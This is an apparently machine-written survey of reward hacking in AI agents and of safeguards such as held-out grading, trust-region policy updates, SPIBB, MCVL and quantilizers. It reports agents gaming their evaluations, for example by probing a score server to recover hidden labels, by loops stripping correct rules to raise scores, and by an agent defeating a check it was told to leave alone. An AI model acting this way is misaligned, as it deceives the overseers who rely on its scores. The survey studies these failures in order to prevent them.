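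Wahi discovered the copying because of a mistake in the test. One of the 47 cases required the agent to report a single period in a standard opening clause as a fatal violation. No honest review would produce that answer, so a perfect score had to mean something was wrong. Wahi now adds impossible cases on purpose, which can reveal cheating by methods that nobody thought to block, unless an agent learns to fail those cases deliberately.

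Preventing access to the answers doesn't help if the test is wrong. One of Wahi's loops was improving the instructions for a model that rates code from 1 to 5. A proposed change replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The model's output no longer contained any ratings, and the testing software silently filled in a 3 for each one. Those 3s happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the model's earlier ratings were, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop accepted the change.

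In another case, a software bug had labeled a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the omission and lost points for it. The loop then removed the rules about tax clauses from the agent's instructions. This made the agent worse at its real task, and the keep-if-better rule preserved the change because restoring the correct rules would have lowered the score. Wahi's paper is one engineer's account of one group of systems, with mostly small test sets and single runs. It is good evidence that such failures occur in practice, but not of how often they occur.

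### How much a score gives away

Anthropic took more precautions in an experiment on automated alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, as a small-scale version of humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

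Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 in parallel reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. The agents chose how to work, because fixed workflows had performed worse during development. They had no access to the correct labels and could not edit the test. They sent their predictions to a remote server, which returned only a score.

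That was still enough for the agents to exploit it. In the extreme case, an agent trained many copies of a model with different random seeds, kept the copy that scored best, and used it to train the next generation. This loop keeps only what scores better, so it selects partly for luck. Agents also recovered some of the correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions prevented this only when the limit was extreme, such as ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. Under more practical limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks.

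Other shortcuts didn't depend on the server. On math problems, the agents noticed that the most common answer was often correct. On programming problems, they ran the code to see whether it worked, which made both the weak teacher and the strong model unnecessary. The researchers had not predicted any of these methods, and when they blocked some, the agents found new ones. The researchers therefore ran the main search only on a third dataset, where models judge chat responses, and the 0.97 comes from that dataset.

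The agents could query the test set without limit, and 0.97 was selected from the results, so it is probably too high. Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' ideas on the math and programming data, allowing only the ideas' settings to change. The best idea worked on both, and the other worked only on math. They also tried an idea that had scored 0.78 on the original problem in Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result there by half a point, which is within the range of noise. They suspect that they adapted the idea poorly. Whatever the cause, its score on the original problem was a poor guide to how useful it would be elsewhere.

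### Selecting on results the agent never sees

AIDE², a system from September 2026, also kept its final test data hidden, but agents could not query the hidden score while they worked. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves a piece of code using a public score, then submits one solution, which the system grades on private data. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's code, and the system keeps the rewrite only if the average private grade goes up.

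Because the outer loop grades agents on private data, an agent gains nothing by fitting its solutions to flaws in the public score that are absent from that data. Agents whose solutions still work on the private data get better grades, so the outer loop could reduce reward hacking without measuring it.

In the eight-day main run, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, raising the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. The researchers work at Weco AI, which sells research agents. Its production agent scored 0.749 on the same tasks. The outer agent could see the private grades, so 0.778 is a score the system selected for. The final agent also matched or beat the production agent on all four benchmarks that played no part in the selection, which is better evidence.

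To measure reward hacking, Srikanth and colleagues had the agents write faster routines for graphics processors, a kind of task that the loops had never included. The agents saw how fast each routine ran on its own. The researchers then inserted the routines into three real training programs and checked how much of the speedup remained in 38 combinations of routine and program.

| Agent | Share of combinations with reward hacking |
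|---|---|
| Original agent | 55% |
| Accepted at rewrite 47 | 39% |
| Accepted at rewrite 85 (final) | 32% |
| Weco AI's production agent | 39% |

The drop from 55% to 32% is a difference of about nine of the 38 combinations. This is encouraging but uncertain, especially since combinations that share a routine or a training program are not independent. The final agent leads the production agent by about three combinations.

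The cause of the improvement is also unknown, because Srikanth and colleagues could not tell which rewrites were responsible and did not run a comparison in which the outer loop selected on public scores. One rewrite added to every request for code a reminder that private data would determine the score and that the solution should generalize. The researchers in the Quran study told their agents something similar, so the reminder alone might explain some of the improvement. A second addition penalized suspiciously high scores, but it can't have contributed much, because it changed no choices when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it on the held-out runs.

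The private grading was not fully isolated, because an agent under selection could alter how the system graded its work. On one task, the scoring script failed completely whenever a single test case crashed, and the final agent's code included a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues present the patch as a helpful repair, which it seems to have been. But an agent could have used the same access to inflate its grade, and the acceptance rule would have favored that change.

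The rewrites also changed how the agent searches. The original always built on its highest-scoring solution. The final version divides its effort among five strategies and regularly switches strategies while continuing from its best solution, which helps it get past plateaus. The outer loop strictly kept the best agent, but it produced an agent that searches less greedily, which probably makes it better at reaching high scores.

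### Requiring more than a higher score

Another safeguard is to make candidates pass a separate test before they can become the incumbent. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which an agent writes benchmarks for other AI agents. A version counted as better if the agents attempting it scored lower, so the easiest way to succeed would be to write impossible tasks. To prevent this, the researchers required the benchmark-writing agent to supply a reference solution that passed its own test, and a language model had to approve each version on five criteria, including correctness and feasibility.

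In one run, the fifth version brought the solvers' score down to 47.4, the lowest so far, but failed the feasibility criterion. The loop went back to the third version, and the eighth version met all five criteria with a score of 43.5. If the loop had used only the score, it would have built on the fifth version. The same model wrote and judged the benchmarks, so it could have overlooked its own mistakes. But a solver from another company, whose results the loop never used, also scored low, at 39.1.

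Wahi is more skeptical of letting a language model decide. In one loop, the model that judged an agent's explanations favored certain technical terms, and the loop changed the agent's instructions so that every explanation began with those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects.

Wahi's current system accepts a change only if it passes fixed mechanical checks, such as a limit on the number of edits and a scan for instructions to read files. A language model must also approve the change, but it cannot override a failed check. The system then reruns the tests, and the pass rate must not fall.

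In about fifty rounds, these rules blocked or reversed 13 changes. Six of them had passed the mechanical checks and the model's review but lowered the pass rate when tested, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. On the largest set of cases, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases that the loop used and by 10.5 points on 19 that it didn't. The similar gains give no sign of memorization, though 19 cases allow only a rough check.

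### Finding the problem afterward

Agents leave detailed logs, so people or other models can look for reward hacking after a run. Li and colleagues built HackBench to test this, using 169 records of AI agents doing machine learning research. Half of the records have more than 264 commands, and the median number of hacking commands is one. In 41 records the hacks occurred naturally. In the other 128, a language model inserted them into honest runs and adjusted the later output to match.

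The researchers asked eight models to identify the exact commands. The best, Claude Opus 5, found 73% of them on average, and 70% of the commands it flagged were correct. Its F1 score, which combines the two measures, was about 65 out of 100, and six of the eight models scored below 53. Since every record contains a hack, the test doesn't measure how often a monitor would raise a false alarm about a run without one, which a developer screening hundreds of overnight runs would also need to know.

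Li and colleagues inserted most of the hacks themselves because natural ones were hard to collect. In their early experiments, agents rarely hacked when the instructions explicitly prohibited it. A prohibition is easy to add, and neither Karpathy's instructions nor those in the Quran study relied on one to prevent memorization of answers. But prohibitions aren't reliable protection. The agent that defeated the check in the Darwin Gödel Machine did so by changing something it had been instructed to leave alone.

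## Policy updates that limit each step or demand proof of improvement

A keep-if-better loop has to run a new policy to test whether it is worse. In reinforcement learning, running a bad policy can crash a robot or lose customers, so researchers have looked for ways to rule out bad updates in advance. Some methods limit how far each update can move the policy. Others require statistical evidence that a new policy is at least as good as the old one before it takes over. Both approaches have theorems about when an update cannot make a policy worse, but "worse" in these theorems always means lower measured reward.

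### Mixing in a little of the new policy

A policy's return is the total reward it collects, with later rewards counting for less. Each step into the future multiplies a reward's weight by a discount factor $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has a little over a third of the weight of an immediate one. The advantage of an action is how much the return would change if the agent took that action once and then went back to its usual policy.

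A simple way to improve a policy is to estimate the advantage of each action and switch to the action with the highest estimate in every state. This never lowers the return if the estimates are exact, but it can if they contain errors. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) starts from a known bound on this loss. If the estimates of average future reward are off by up to $e$, the new policy can be worse by up to $2\gamma e/(1-\gamma)$, or $198e$ for $\gamma = 0.99$. An error of half a percent of the maximum reward could therefore eliminate almost all of the reward, because the agent may repeat its mistake at every later step.

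Their method, conservative policy iteration, mixes a small share $\alpha$ of the new policy $\pi'$ into the old one:

$$\pi_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\pi'.$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, the new policy makes one decision in a hundred. Let $A$ be its average advantage in the states that the old policy visits. The expected gain is roughly proportional to $\alpha A$. This estimate is wrong only when the agent departs from the old policy at least twice, because the advantages already account for a single departure. The possible loss therefore grows with $\alpha^2$, so a small enough $\alpha$ gives an improvement whenever $A$ is positive. Kakade and Langford prove that $\alpha = (1-\gamma)A/4R$, where $R$ is the maximum reward, guarantees a gain of at least $A^2/8R$.

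This gain is tiny even in favorable cases. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$, $R = 1$ and $A = 0.1$, so a single decision by the new policy raises average future reward by a tenth of the maximum. The new policy may then make only one decision in 4,000, and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125.

The method also needs a lot of data to estimate $A$. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) tried it on a grid of 16 squares, and 1,400 recorded runs were not enough for a single change to the policy. They add that Kakade and Langford meant their analysis to explain how the method scales to larger problems, not to serve as a practical safety guarantee.

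### From a guarantee to a rule of thumb

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the result from mixtures to any change of policy. Let $\eta$ be the return, and let $L$ be an estimate of the new policy's return that assumes the agent keeps visiting the same states as before. Their theorem is

$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}}) \;\ge\; L(\pi_{\text{new}}) - C\cdot \mathrm{KL}_{\max}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}), \qquad C=\frac{4\varepsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

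Here $\mathrm{KL}_{\max}$ is the KL divergence in the state where the two policies differ most, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest absolute advantage. If the policy doesn't change, the divergence is zero and the right-hand side equals the current return. A new policy that maximizes the right-hand side therefore cannot have a lower return than the old one. Like an elitist rule, this update prevents the return from falling, but it doesn't require running the new policy first. The proof assumes exact advantages.

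With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, $C$ is 39,600, so a step with a KL divergence of 0.01 carries a penalty of 396 but can raise the estimated return by at most 14. Since no advantage is below −1, no change of policy can lower the return by more than 100, so the theorem adds no guarantee for such a step. It can guarantee an improvement only for divergences below about 0.000013, almost 800 times smaller.

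Schulman and colleagues found these steps too small to be practical. The algorithm they ran, TRPO, replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the KL divergence, which they set at 0.01 in all their experiments. The limit applies to the average divergence over the states visited, because the state with the largest divergence is too hard to find. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) show that such a limit bounds how much a single step can reduce performance, a much weaker guarantee than improvement.

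In practice, policies trained with TRPO usually improved steadily anyway. Simulated robots trained with it learned to swim, hop and walk, while those trained with a fixed-penalty version never learned to hop or walk forward.

Two years later, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced the limit with something simpler. Their method, PPO, looks at the ratio $r$ between an action's new and old probabilities. For each recorded action with estimated advantage $A$, it maximizes

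$$\min\big(rA,\; \mathrm{clip}(r,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big),$$

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearest end of the range. If an action turned out better than expected, the policy gains by making it more likely, but only until its probability has grown by 20%. If an action turned out worse, the policy gains by making it up to 20% less likely. Changes in the wrong direction count in full.

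The researchers tested several ways of limiting updates on seven simulated robot tasks. On their scale, the random starting policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1.

| Limit on each update | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | −0.39 |
| Fixed KL penalty, best setting | 0.72 |
| KL penalty adjusted after each update, best setting | 0.74 |
| Clipping at 20% | 0.82 |

Without a limit on step size, training made one of the robots perform far worse than it had with its random starting policy, which pulled the average score below zero. The limit evidently prevents a few oversized updates from ruining a policy.

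However, clipping only removes the reward for moving the policy further and doesn't stop it from moving. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) points out that the KL divergence can still grow without bound, and adds a term that pulls the policy back once it has left the trust region. According to *Mirror Learning* (2022), PPO fails to limit the size of updates, whether measured by KL divergence or probability ratios, yet it has stabilized training on a wide variety of tasks.

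Some researchers still aim for a real guarantee. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) describes a method that maintained a lower bound on performance in classical control tasks and did at least as well as the methods it was compared with. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026), which is about training on problems with checkable answers, starts from the same kind of bound as TRPO and, like TRPO, replaces the worst case with an average.

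### How small steps add up

All these limits apply to the distance from the current policy, so they move with it. Policy drift can be measured by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of actions. This distance ranges from 0 to 1 and, by Pinsker's inequality, is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. A KL divergence of 0.01 therefore allows a change of about 0.07 per update. After 15 updates, these changes can add up to 1.06, which is more than the maximum of 1, so the limit no longer rules out any policy.

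Such a large drift is possible even when every update obeys the limit. Suppose that in some state an agent takes a harmful action 1% of the time, and each update makes this action as much more likely as a KL limit of 0.01 allows:

| Updates | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the harmful action | 1% | 3% | 20% | 54% | 85% | over 99% |

Starting from a much lower probability hardly helps, because the same limit lets an action's probability rise from one in a million to one in a hundred in a single update. TRPO's runs on Atari video games lasted 500 updates.

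Real training is often slower than this, since an agent has to try an action before training can reinforce it, and few updates push all the way in one direction. But if the harmful action earns a higher measured reward, the updates will keep making it more likely, much as single steps led the elitist climber to the worst of the ten policies. Limiting the total change requires measuring distance from a fixed reference policy instead.

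Small steps give designers more chances to examine a policy before it has changed much, provided they can judge it by something other than the measured reward.

### Testing a new policy on old data

Thomas and colleagues take a different approach, in which a policy may change a great deal as long as it first passes a statistical test. Their procedure uses recorded runs of earlier policies:

1. The designers choose a minimum return, such as the estimated return of the current policy, and an acceptable error rate, such as 5%.
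2. The algorithm sets aside four fifths of the recorded runs for testing.
3. It uses the remaining fifth to choose a single candidate.
4. It uses the test runs to calculate a lower confidence bound on the candidate's return.
5. If the bound reaches the minimum, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it reports "No Solution Found", and the old policy stays in place.

Testing only one candidate on the reserved data avoids the winner's curse. But the candidate has never run, so the algorithm has to estimate its return from runs of other policies, giving more weight to runs the candidate would have been more likely to produce. If the candidate is twice as likely to take each of the ten actions in a run as the policy that produced the run, that run gets a weight of $2^{10}$, or 1,024. A few such runs can dominate the estimate and make it very uncertain.

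When data are scarce, the researchers search only among mixtures of the initial policy and a new one, as in Kakade and Langford's update. Here the mixture is meant to prevent overfitting, which is choosing a policy that looks good only on the data used to find it.

The test was practical on small problems. In Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill, the most cautious version of the test allowed an improvement after 900 runs, or 400 when the search used mixtures. A version that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data could improve the policy after as few as 50. The researchers allowed an error rate of 5%, but fewer than 0.6% of policies that passed in Mountain Car were wrongly accepted. They found no errors on the grid or in a simulation based on a large company's advertising data.

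The algorithm can also run repeatedly, collecting new data each time with the best policy accepted so far. The original paper stated that over any number of rounds, the chance of ever accepting a policy below the minimum was at most twice the error rate of one round. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this upper bound to the error rate of one round times the number of rounds. At 5% per round, the bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything. Keeping the total at 5% over 100 rounds would require an error rate of 0.05% per test, which takes much more data.

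In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues kept the minimum fixed at the initial policy's estimated return. This gives the procedure an advantage over a step limit, because many small losses cannot add up to a return below the minimum unless one of the tests makes an error.

The guarantee also assumes that the environment stays the same. Thomas and colleagues mention that companies often retrain their advertising policies every day because their environments change. The repeated version they recommend reuses old test data to choose later candidates, which weakens the guarantee. They expected the resulting bias to be small compared with the caution built into the strictest test.

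### Keeping the old policy where data are thin

A test that accepts or rejects a whole policy can waste good data, because it may reject a candidate that is clearly better in common situations but uncertain in rare ones. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, decide separately for each action in each state. Their method, SPIBB, counts how often each action appears in the data for that state. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the old policy's probability for that action. It can redistribute the remaining probability freely.

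Suppose the old policy chooses action A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. The data contain hundreds of examples of A and B but only three of C, and all three had very high rewards. An ordinary algorithm would switch to C. SPIBB leaves C at 20% and gives the other 80% to whichever of A and B looks better. This is a sensible defense against the winner's curse, since actions with few observations are the most likely to look best by luck.

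Laroche and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the new policy is worse than the old one by at most a certain margin, which shrinks as the threshold rises. They start from an earlier result on how much data is enough if every action can change freely. For a grid of 25 squares with four actions, a discount factor of 0.95, and a permitted loss of a tenth of the maximum return at 95% confidence, that result requires about 8 million observations of each action in each square. Designers who use Laroche and colleagues' method can choose a much lower threshold and accept a weaker guarantee.

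The experiments were more encouraging than this calculation. The researchers generated 100,000 random datasets for each setting. On randomly generated problems, SPIBB had a better average than competing methods, both across all results and across the worst 1%. A looser variant can make a rarely observed action less likely but not more likely. It has no formal guarantee, but it was even safer in the experiments and performed better in most of them.

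SPIBB can block an exploit only while the exploit is rare in the data. Suppose C in the example gets its high rewards by tampering with a sensor. The new policy still chooses C 20% of the time, so the next batch of data may contain hundreds of examples of C. The algorithm can then switch to C entirely. More data only confirms that tampering earns a high measured reward, so Thomas and colleagues' test would also accept the change.

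### Sudden drops in true reward

PPO's limits on each update did not prevent reward hacking in experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (*The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, 2022). They trained small neural networks on four simulated tasks: directing traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing an Atari game. They paired each task's true reward with one or more flawed proxies, nine in all, and varied the size of the networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. With five of the proxies, larger networks ended with a lower true reward. The drop was sudden in four of those cases, all on the traffic and pandemic tasks, where they used PPO.

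In one traffic task, a network controlled a car merging onto a highway. The designers wanted short commutes, but the proxy was the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge while slowing the other cars slightly, but larger ones stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the cars on the highway, which were more numerous, could keep up their speed, but the people in the stopped car never finished their commute.

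The sudden drops appeared between separately trained networks of different sizes, so a small network's good behavior is weak evidence about a larger one trained in the same way. The drops don't show that true reward collapsed suddenly within a training run. On the Atari game, where the researchers varied the length of training and used a different algorithm, true reward rose and then fell as training continued.

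Some of the five failures depend on what counts as the true reward, though the traffic example is less debatable. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk, which the proxy rewarded. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they had defined the true reward as low cost, and the treatment used more insulin.

A positive correlation between proxy and true reward did not prevent these failures. In most cases the two were still strongly correlated for the trained policies, although less strongly than early in training.

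The researchers also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. They measured how often a detector gave a bad policy a higher alarm score than an acceptable one, where guessing would give 50%. Each of the three detectors reached 88% to 89% on its best task but fell below 60% on at least one other, so a difference in actions is an unreliable sign of hacking.

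### Averaging over many nearby models

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained a language model by varying its parameters, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning varies a model's actions and reinforces those that earn a high reward. In each round they made 30 copies of the model, added a little random noise to all the parameters of each copy, and scored the copies. They then shifted the original model's parameters toward the noise from high-scoring copies and away from the noise from low-scoring ones. The method never keeps the best copy and applies every update without checking whether the model has improved, so it isn't elitist search despite its name.

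It raised the accuracy of a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters from 31% to 67% on an arithmetic puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. PPO reached 55%.

The evidence about reward hacking comes from another task, in which the researchers trained the same model to give short answers. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer, so a model could get a high reward without answering the question. The researchers compared their evolution strategy with GRPO, a variant of PPO that judges each answer against other answers to the same prompt. With little or no penalty for departing from the original model, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. A larger penalty prevented this. Models trained with the evolution strategy had no such penalty and never produced these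 answers.

The evolution strategy also changed the model less. Its highest-scoring setting reached a reward of 0.92 at a KL divergence of 0.8 from the original model, while GRPO's best setting without hacking reached 0.91 at a divergence of 1.6. But the comparison covers only one model and one very simple reward, with four runs per setting.

Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. First, reinforcement learning makes a random choice at every word, so it has many chances to find, by accident, a symbol that exploits the reward. Second, their method improves the average score of many models with slightly different parameters. An exploit that works only with finely tuned parameters scores badly on average because most of those models can't use it. They have not tested this explanation directly.

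If it is right, the protection covers only fragile exploits. An answer that flatters the user or pads its length would probably keep its high score after a small change to the parameters. Averaging can also remove a barrier that was keeping the search away from a bad policy. In the changed version of the ten-policy example, a dip in the score at policy 9 stopped the climber at policy 8, the best one. Suppose the climber instead averages each policy's score with those of its immediate neighbors:

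| Policy | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | 7 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Average with neighbors | 7.0 | 7.3 | 8.3 | 8.5 |
| True value | 7 | 8 | 3 | −20 |

The dip has disappeared, and the climber now goes all the way to policy 10.

### Judging an update by current values

The acceptance rules so far all use the same reward that the agent is trained to raise. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, use the agent's existing values instead. Their method, MCVL, works with agents that store their experiences and learn from them repeatedly. The agent also trains a reward model, which predicts the reward for each action. When it receives a reward that differs noticeably from the prediction, it takes these steps before storing the experience:

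1. It makes two copies of itself.
2. It trains both copies for the same number of steps, but only one of them learns from the new experience.
3. It simulates what each copy would then do.
4. It scores both copies with its current reward model and its current estimates of long-term value.
5. It stores the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other.

In one test, an agent is supposed to push a box upward. Pressing a certain button gives a false reward of 5, but reaching the button moves the box down. A copy of the agent that learns from this reward keeps returning to the button. The agent's current reward model comes from a version of the task without the false reward, so it gives this behavior a low score, and the agent discards the experience. In another version of the task, collecting the extra reward doesn't interfere with moving the box up. In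 that version, the agent accepts every experience and learns the best policy, so the method doesn't reject everything unfamiliar.

The researchers tested MCVL on four small grid tasks and three simulated robots, with ten runs each. The ordinary learning algorithms exploited the flawed rewards, but agents trained with MCVL performed about as well on the intended task as agents trained on the true reward. Training the robots took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long with MCVL.

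There is also a guarantee, this time about true value. If the agent's scores are always within some margin of the true value, accepting an experience can lower the true value by at most twice that margin compared with leaving it out. Getting scores that accurate is difficult and depends on starting data without any reward hacking. The researchers collected this data for the grid tasks in versions of the environment with the exploit removed, and for the robots they used random actions, which rarely triggered the exploits. Without this preparation, MCVL did no better than the ordinary algorithm.

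Much of the benefit may come from the clean data alone. The researchers also trained agents on a reward model that they froze after the preparation, with no test for new experiences. These agents matched the ones trained on true reward in five of the seven tasks. They failed on a task in which a forbidden shortcut brings a penalty only when a supervisor is present. MCVL succeeded on that task, but it became less reliable when the researchers increased the supervisors on the screen from one to ten. This change affected only what the agent saw. In one robot run with a frozen reward model, the policy exploited errors in the model, and the predicted return rose far above anything achievable while true performance collapsed.

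The test did not reliably prevent hacking when the researchers compared the policy before and after each single training step. One step barely changes what an agent does. By the time its behavior shifts, its value estimates have already begun to favor the exploit, so the test approves the change. MCVL detects the problem because it trains the copies for much longer, 5,000 steps in the standard grid setup, before evaluating the behavior that the experience leads to.

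Looking that far ahead requires a good simulation. In most tests, the agent used the environment's real rules, although a learned approximation also worked in the box task. In a tomato-watering task where a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato, MCVL worked only with a simulation that tracked which tomatoes were really wet.

MCVL also can't reject an exploit that the agent already values. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to collect the same boosts repeatedly instead of following the track. If the reward model had learned from its starting data that boosts are valuable, both the reward and the agent's current values would favor this behavior, and MCVL would allow it.

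## Staying close to a trusted policy

Limits on each update don't limit the total change, so other designs keep the agent close to a fixed reference policy, such as the way people already do a task. These designs measure closeness in different ways, so they differ in how often the agent may do something harmful that the reference policy rarely does.

### Picking at random from the better actions

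Jessica Taylor proposed a design of this kind, the quantilizer, while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the proposal, describes it as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. A quantilizer works as follows:

1. Start with a base distribution $D$, which gives the probability that a trusted source, such as a person, would take each action. An action can be a single step or a whole plan.
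2. Rank the actions by proxy score.
3. Keep the highest-scoring actions that together have a probability of $q$ under $D$.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to $D$.

The quantilizer imitates the base distribution when $q = 1$. As $q$ approaches zero, it moves toward always picking the highest-scoring action that the trusted source ever takes.

The safety guarantee follows from step 4. The remaining actions have a total probability of $q$, so the quantilizer has to divide their probabilities by $q$ to make them add up to 1. (An action at the cutoff may get less.) Its probability of taking any action $a$ is therefore at most $D(a)/q$. Now let $C(a)$ be the action's hidden cost, the amount by which the proxy score overrates it, and assume that this is never negative. Then

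$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[C] \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,C(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[C].$$

A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ causes at most ten times the expected hidden harm of the base distribution, no matter which actions the score overrates. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple. The pick is very likely fine, even if you can't tell whether any particular apple is good.

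Suppose the base distribution over the ten policies gives probability 0.12 to each of policies 1 to 8, 0.03 to policy 9 and 0.01 to policy 10. Its expected hidden cost is then $0.03 \times 6 + 0.01 \times 30 = 0.48$.

| $q$ | Average proxy score | Average true value | Average hidden cost | Upper bound, $0.48/q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 4.7 | 4.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 7.8 | 5.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
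| 0.05 | 9.0 | −0.6 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 0.01 | 10.0 | −20.0 | 30.0 | 48.0 |

At $q = 0.25$, the quantilizer picks policy 7 or 8 in 84% of cases and the disastrous policy 10 in 4%. At $q = 0.01$, it always picks policy 10, as a maximizer would.

Designers who knew that the average hidden cost was 0.48 could choose $q$ without knowing which policies the score overrates. They would subtract $0.48/q$ from the average proxy score to get the lowest possible true value, then choose the $q$ that makes this result highest. That is $q = 0.28$, where the true value is 6.0. But if they underestimated the average cost as 0.01, the same method would lead them to choose a $q$ between 0.01 and 0.04, where the true value lies between −20 and about −3. This mistake is easy to make because most of the cost comes from a policy with a probability of only 1% under the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* warns that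 lowering $q$ can seem to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly without warning.

### When quantilizing gives the best guarantee

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) considers hidden effects that can be good as well as bad. Carey writes the true value as the proxy score plus a hidden effect, and assumes that the hidden effect is no worse than $-k$ on average under the base distribution. The strategy with the best guarantee then depends on how large the hidden effect of a single action can be.

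| Hidden effect of a single action | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|
| Never good, but can be extremely bad | Quantilizing | Quantilizer's average score minus $k/q$ |
| Never worse than $-c$, but can be extremely good | Maximizing or imitating, whichever guarantees more | Highest score minus $c$, or base distribution's average score minus $k$ |
| Can be extremely good or extremely bad | Imitating | Base distribution's average score minus $k$ |

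The first row is Taylor's original result. Suppose a strategy other than a quantilizer makes one action $1/q$ times as likely as the base distribution does. In the worst case, that action carries all of the hidden cost, so the expected cost is $k/q$. A quantilizer has the same worst case, and no strategy that keeps every action within the $1/q$ limit has a higher average score.

This argument fails in the last row because a hidden benefit can offset a hidden cost in the average. Suppose people choose actions A and B equally often, and A scores higher. A quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ always chooses A. If A has a hidden effect of −1,000 and B has one of +1,000, the average under the base distribution is zero, but the quantilizer loses 1,000. The hidden effects could be arbitrarily large, so the possible loss has no limit.

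Hidden benefits of this kind are common in ordinary work. A technician may inspect a boiler during the day, which earns no points on a productivity score but prevents explosions. A quantilizer that copies only the highest-scoring days would tend to drop the inspections. Taylor's guarantee doesn't cover that loss, because it assumes the score never underrates what people do.

### Quantilizers in three games

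Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with flawed scores. The quantilizers were neural networks that learned to imitate only the best-scoring fraction $q$ of recorded human attempts, with $q$ ranging from 0.5 down to 0.01. Carey compared them with networks that imitated all the attempts and with reinforcement learning agents that maximized the score.

| Task | Proxy score | What the maximizer did | Recorded attempts |
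|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive to the finish on top of a hill | How far right the car is | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing | 901 |
| Hopper: make a one-legged robot hop forward | How far the robot leans forward | Leaned forward and fell over | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball: score points without trapping the ball | Points | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it kept scoring | 380 |

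The quantilizers achieved a higher true value than the maximizers in all three tasks. In Hopper, the quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ also did substantially better than the imitator, but those with a larger $q$ did not. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Taylor's guarantee applied only in Pinball, where trapping the ball could only lower the true value.

A shortage of data may explain some of this. The best 1% of the pinball games is only about four games, while the best 1% of the Hopper attempts is 38. The guarantee also applies to an exact quantilizer, and a network trained on a few examples only roughly approximates one.

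A language model can supply far more examples. A commenter on the forum post *Explained Simply Quantilizers* suggests sampling many answers from a model that people consider safe, estimating the cutoff score for the top fraction, and returning a random answer above it. The commenter adds that best-of-n sampling is simpler and almost as good. This takes at least about $1/q$ samples per choice, which is practical for short answers but not for plans that take days to carry out. Training a policy to act as a quantilizer directly would avoid this repeated sampling, but someone replying on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, calls that an open problem.

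### How much a quantilizer can choose

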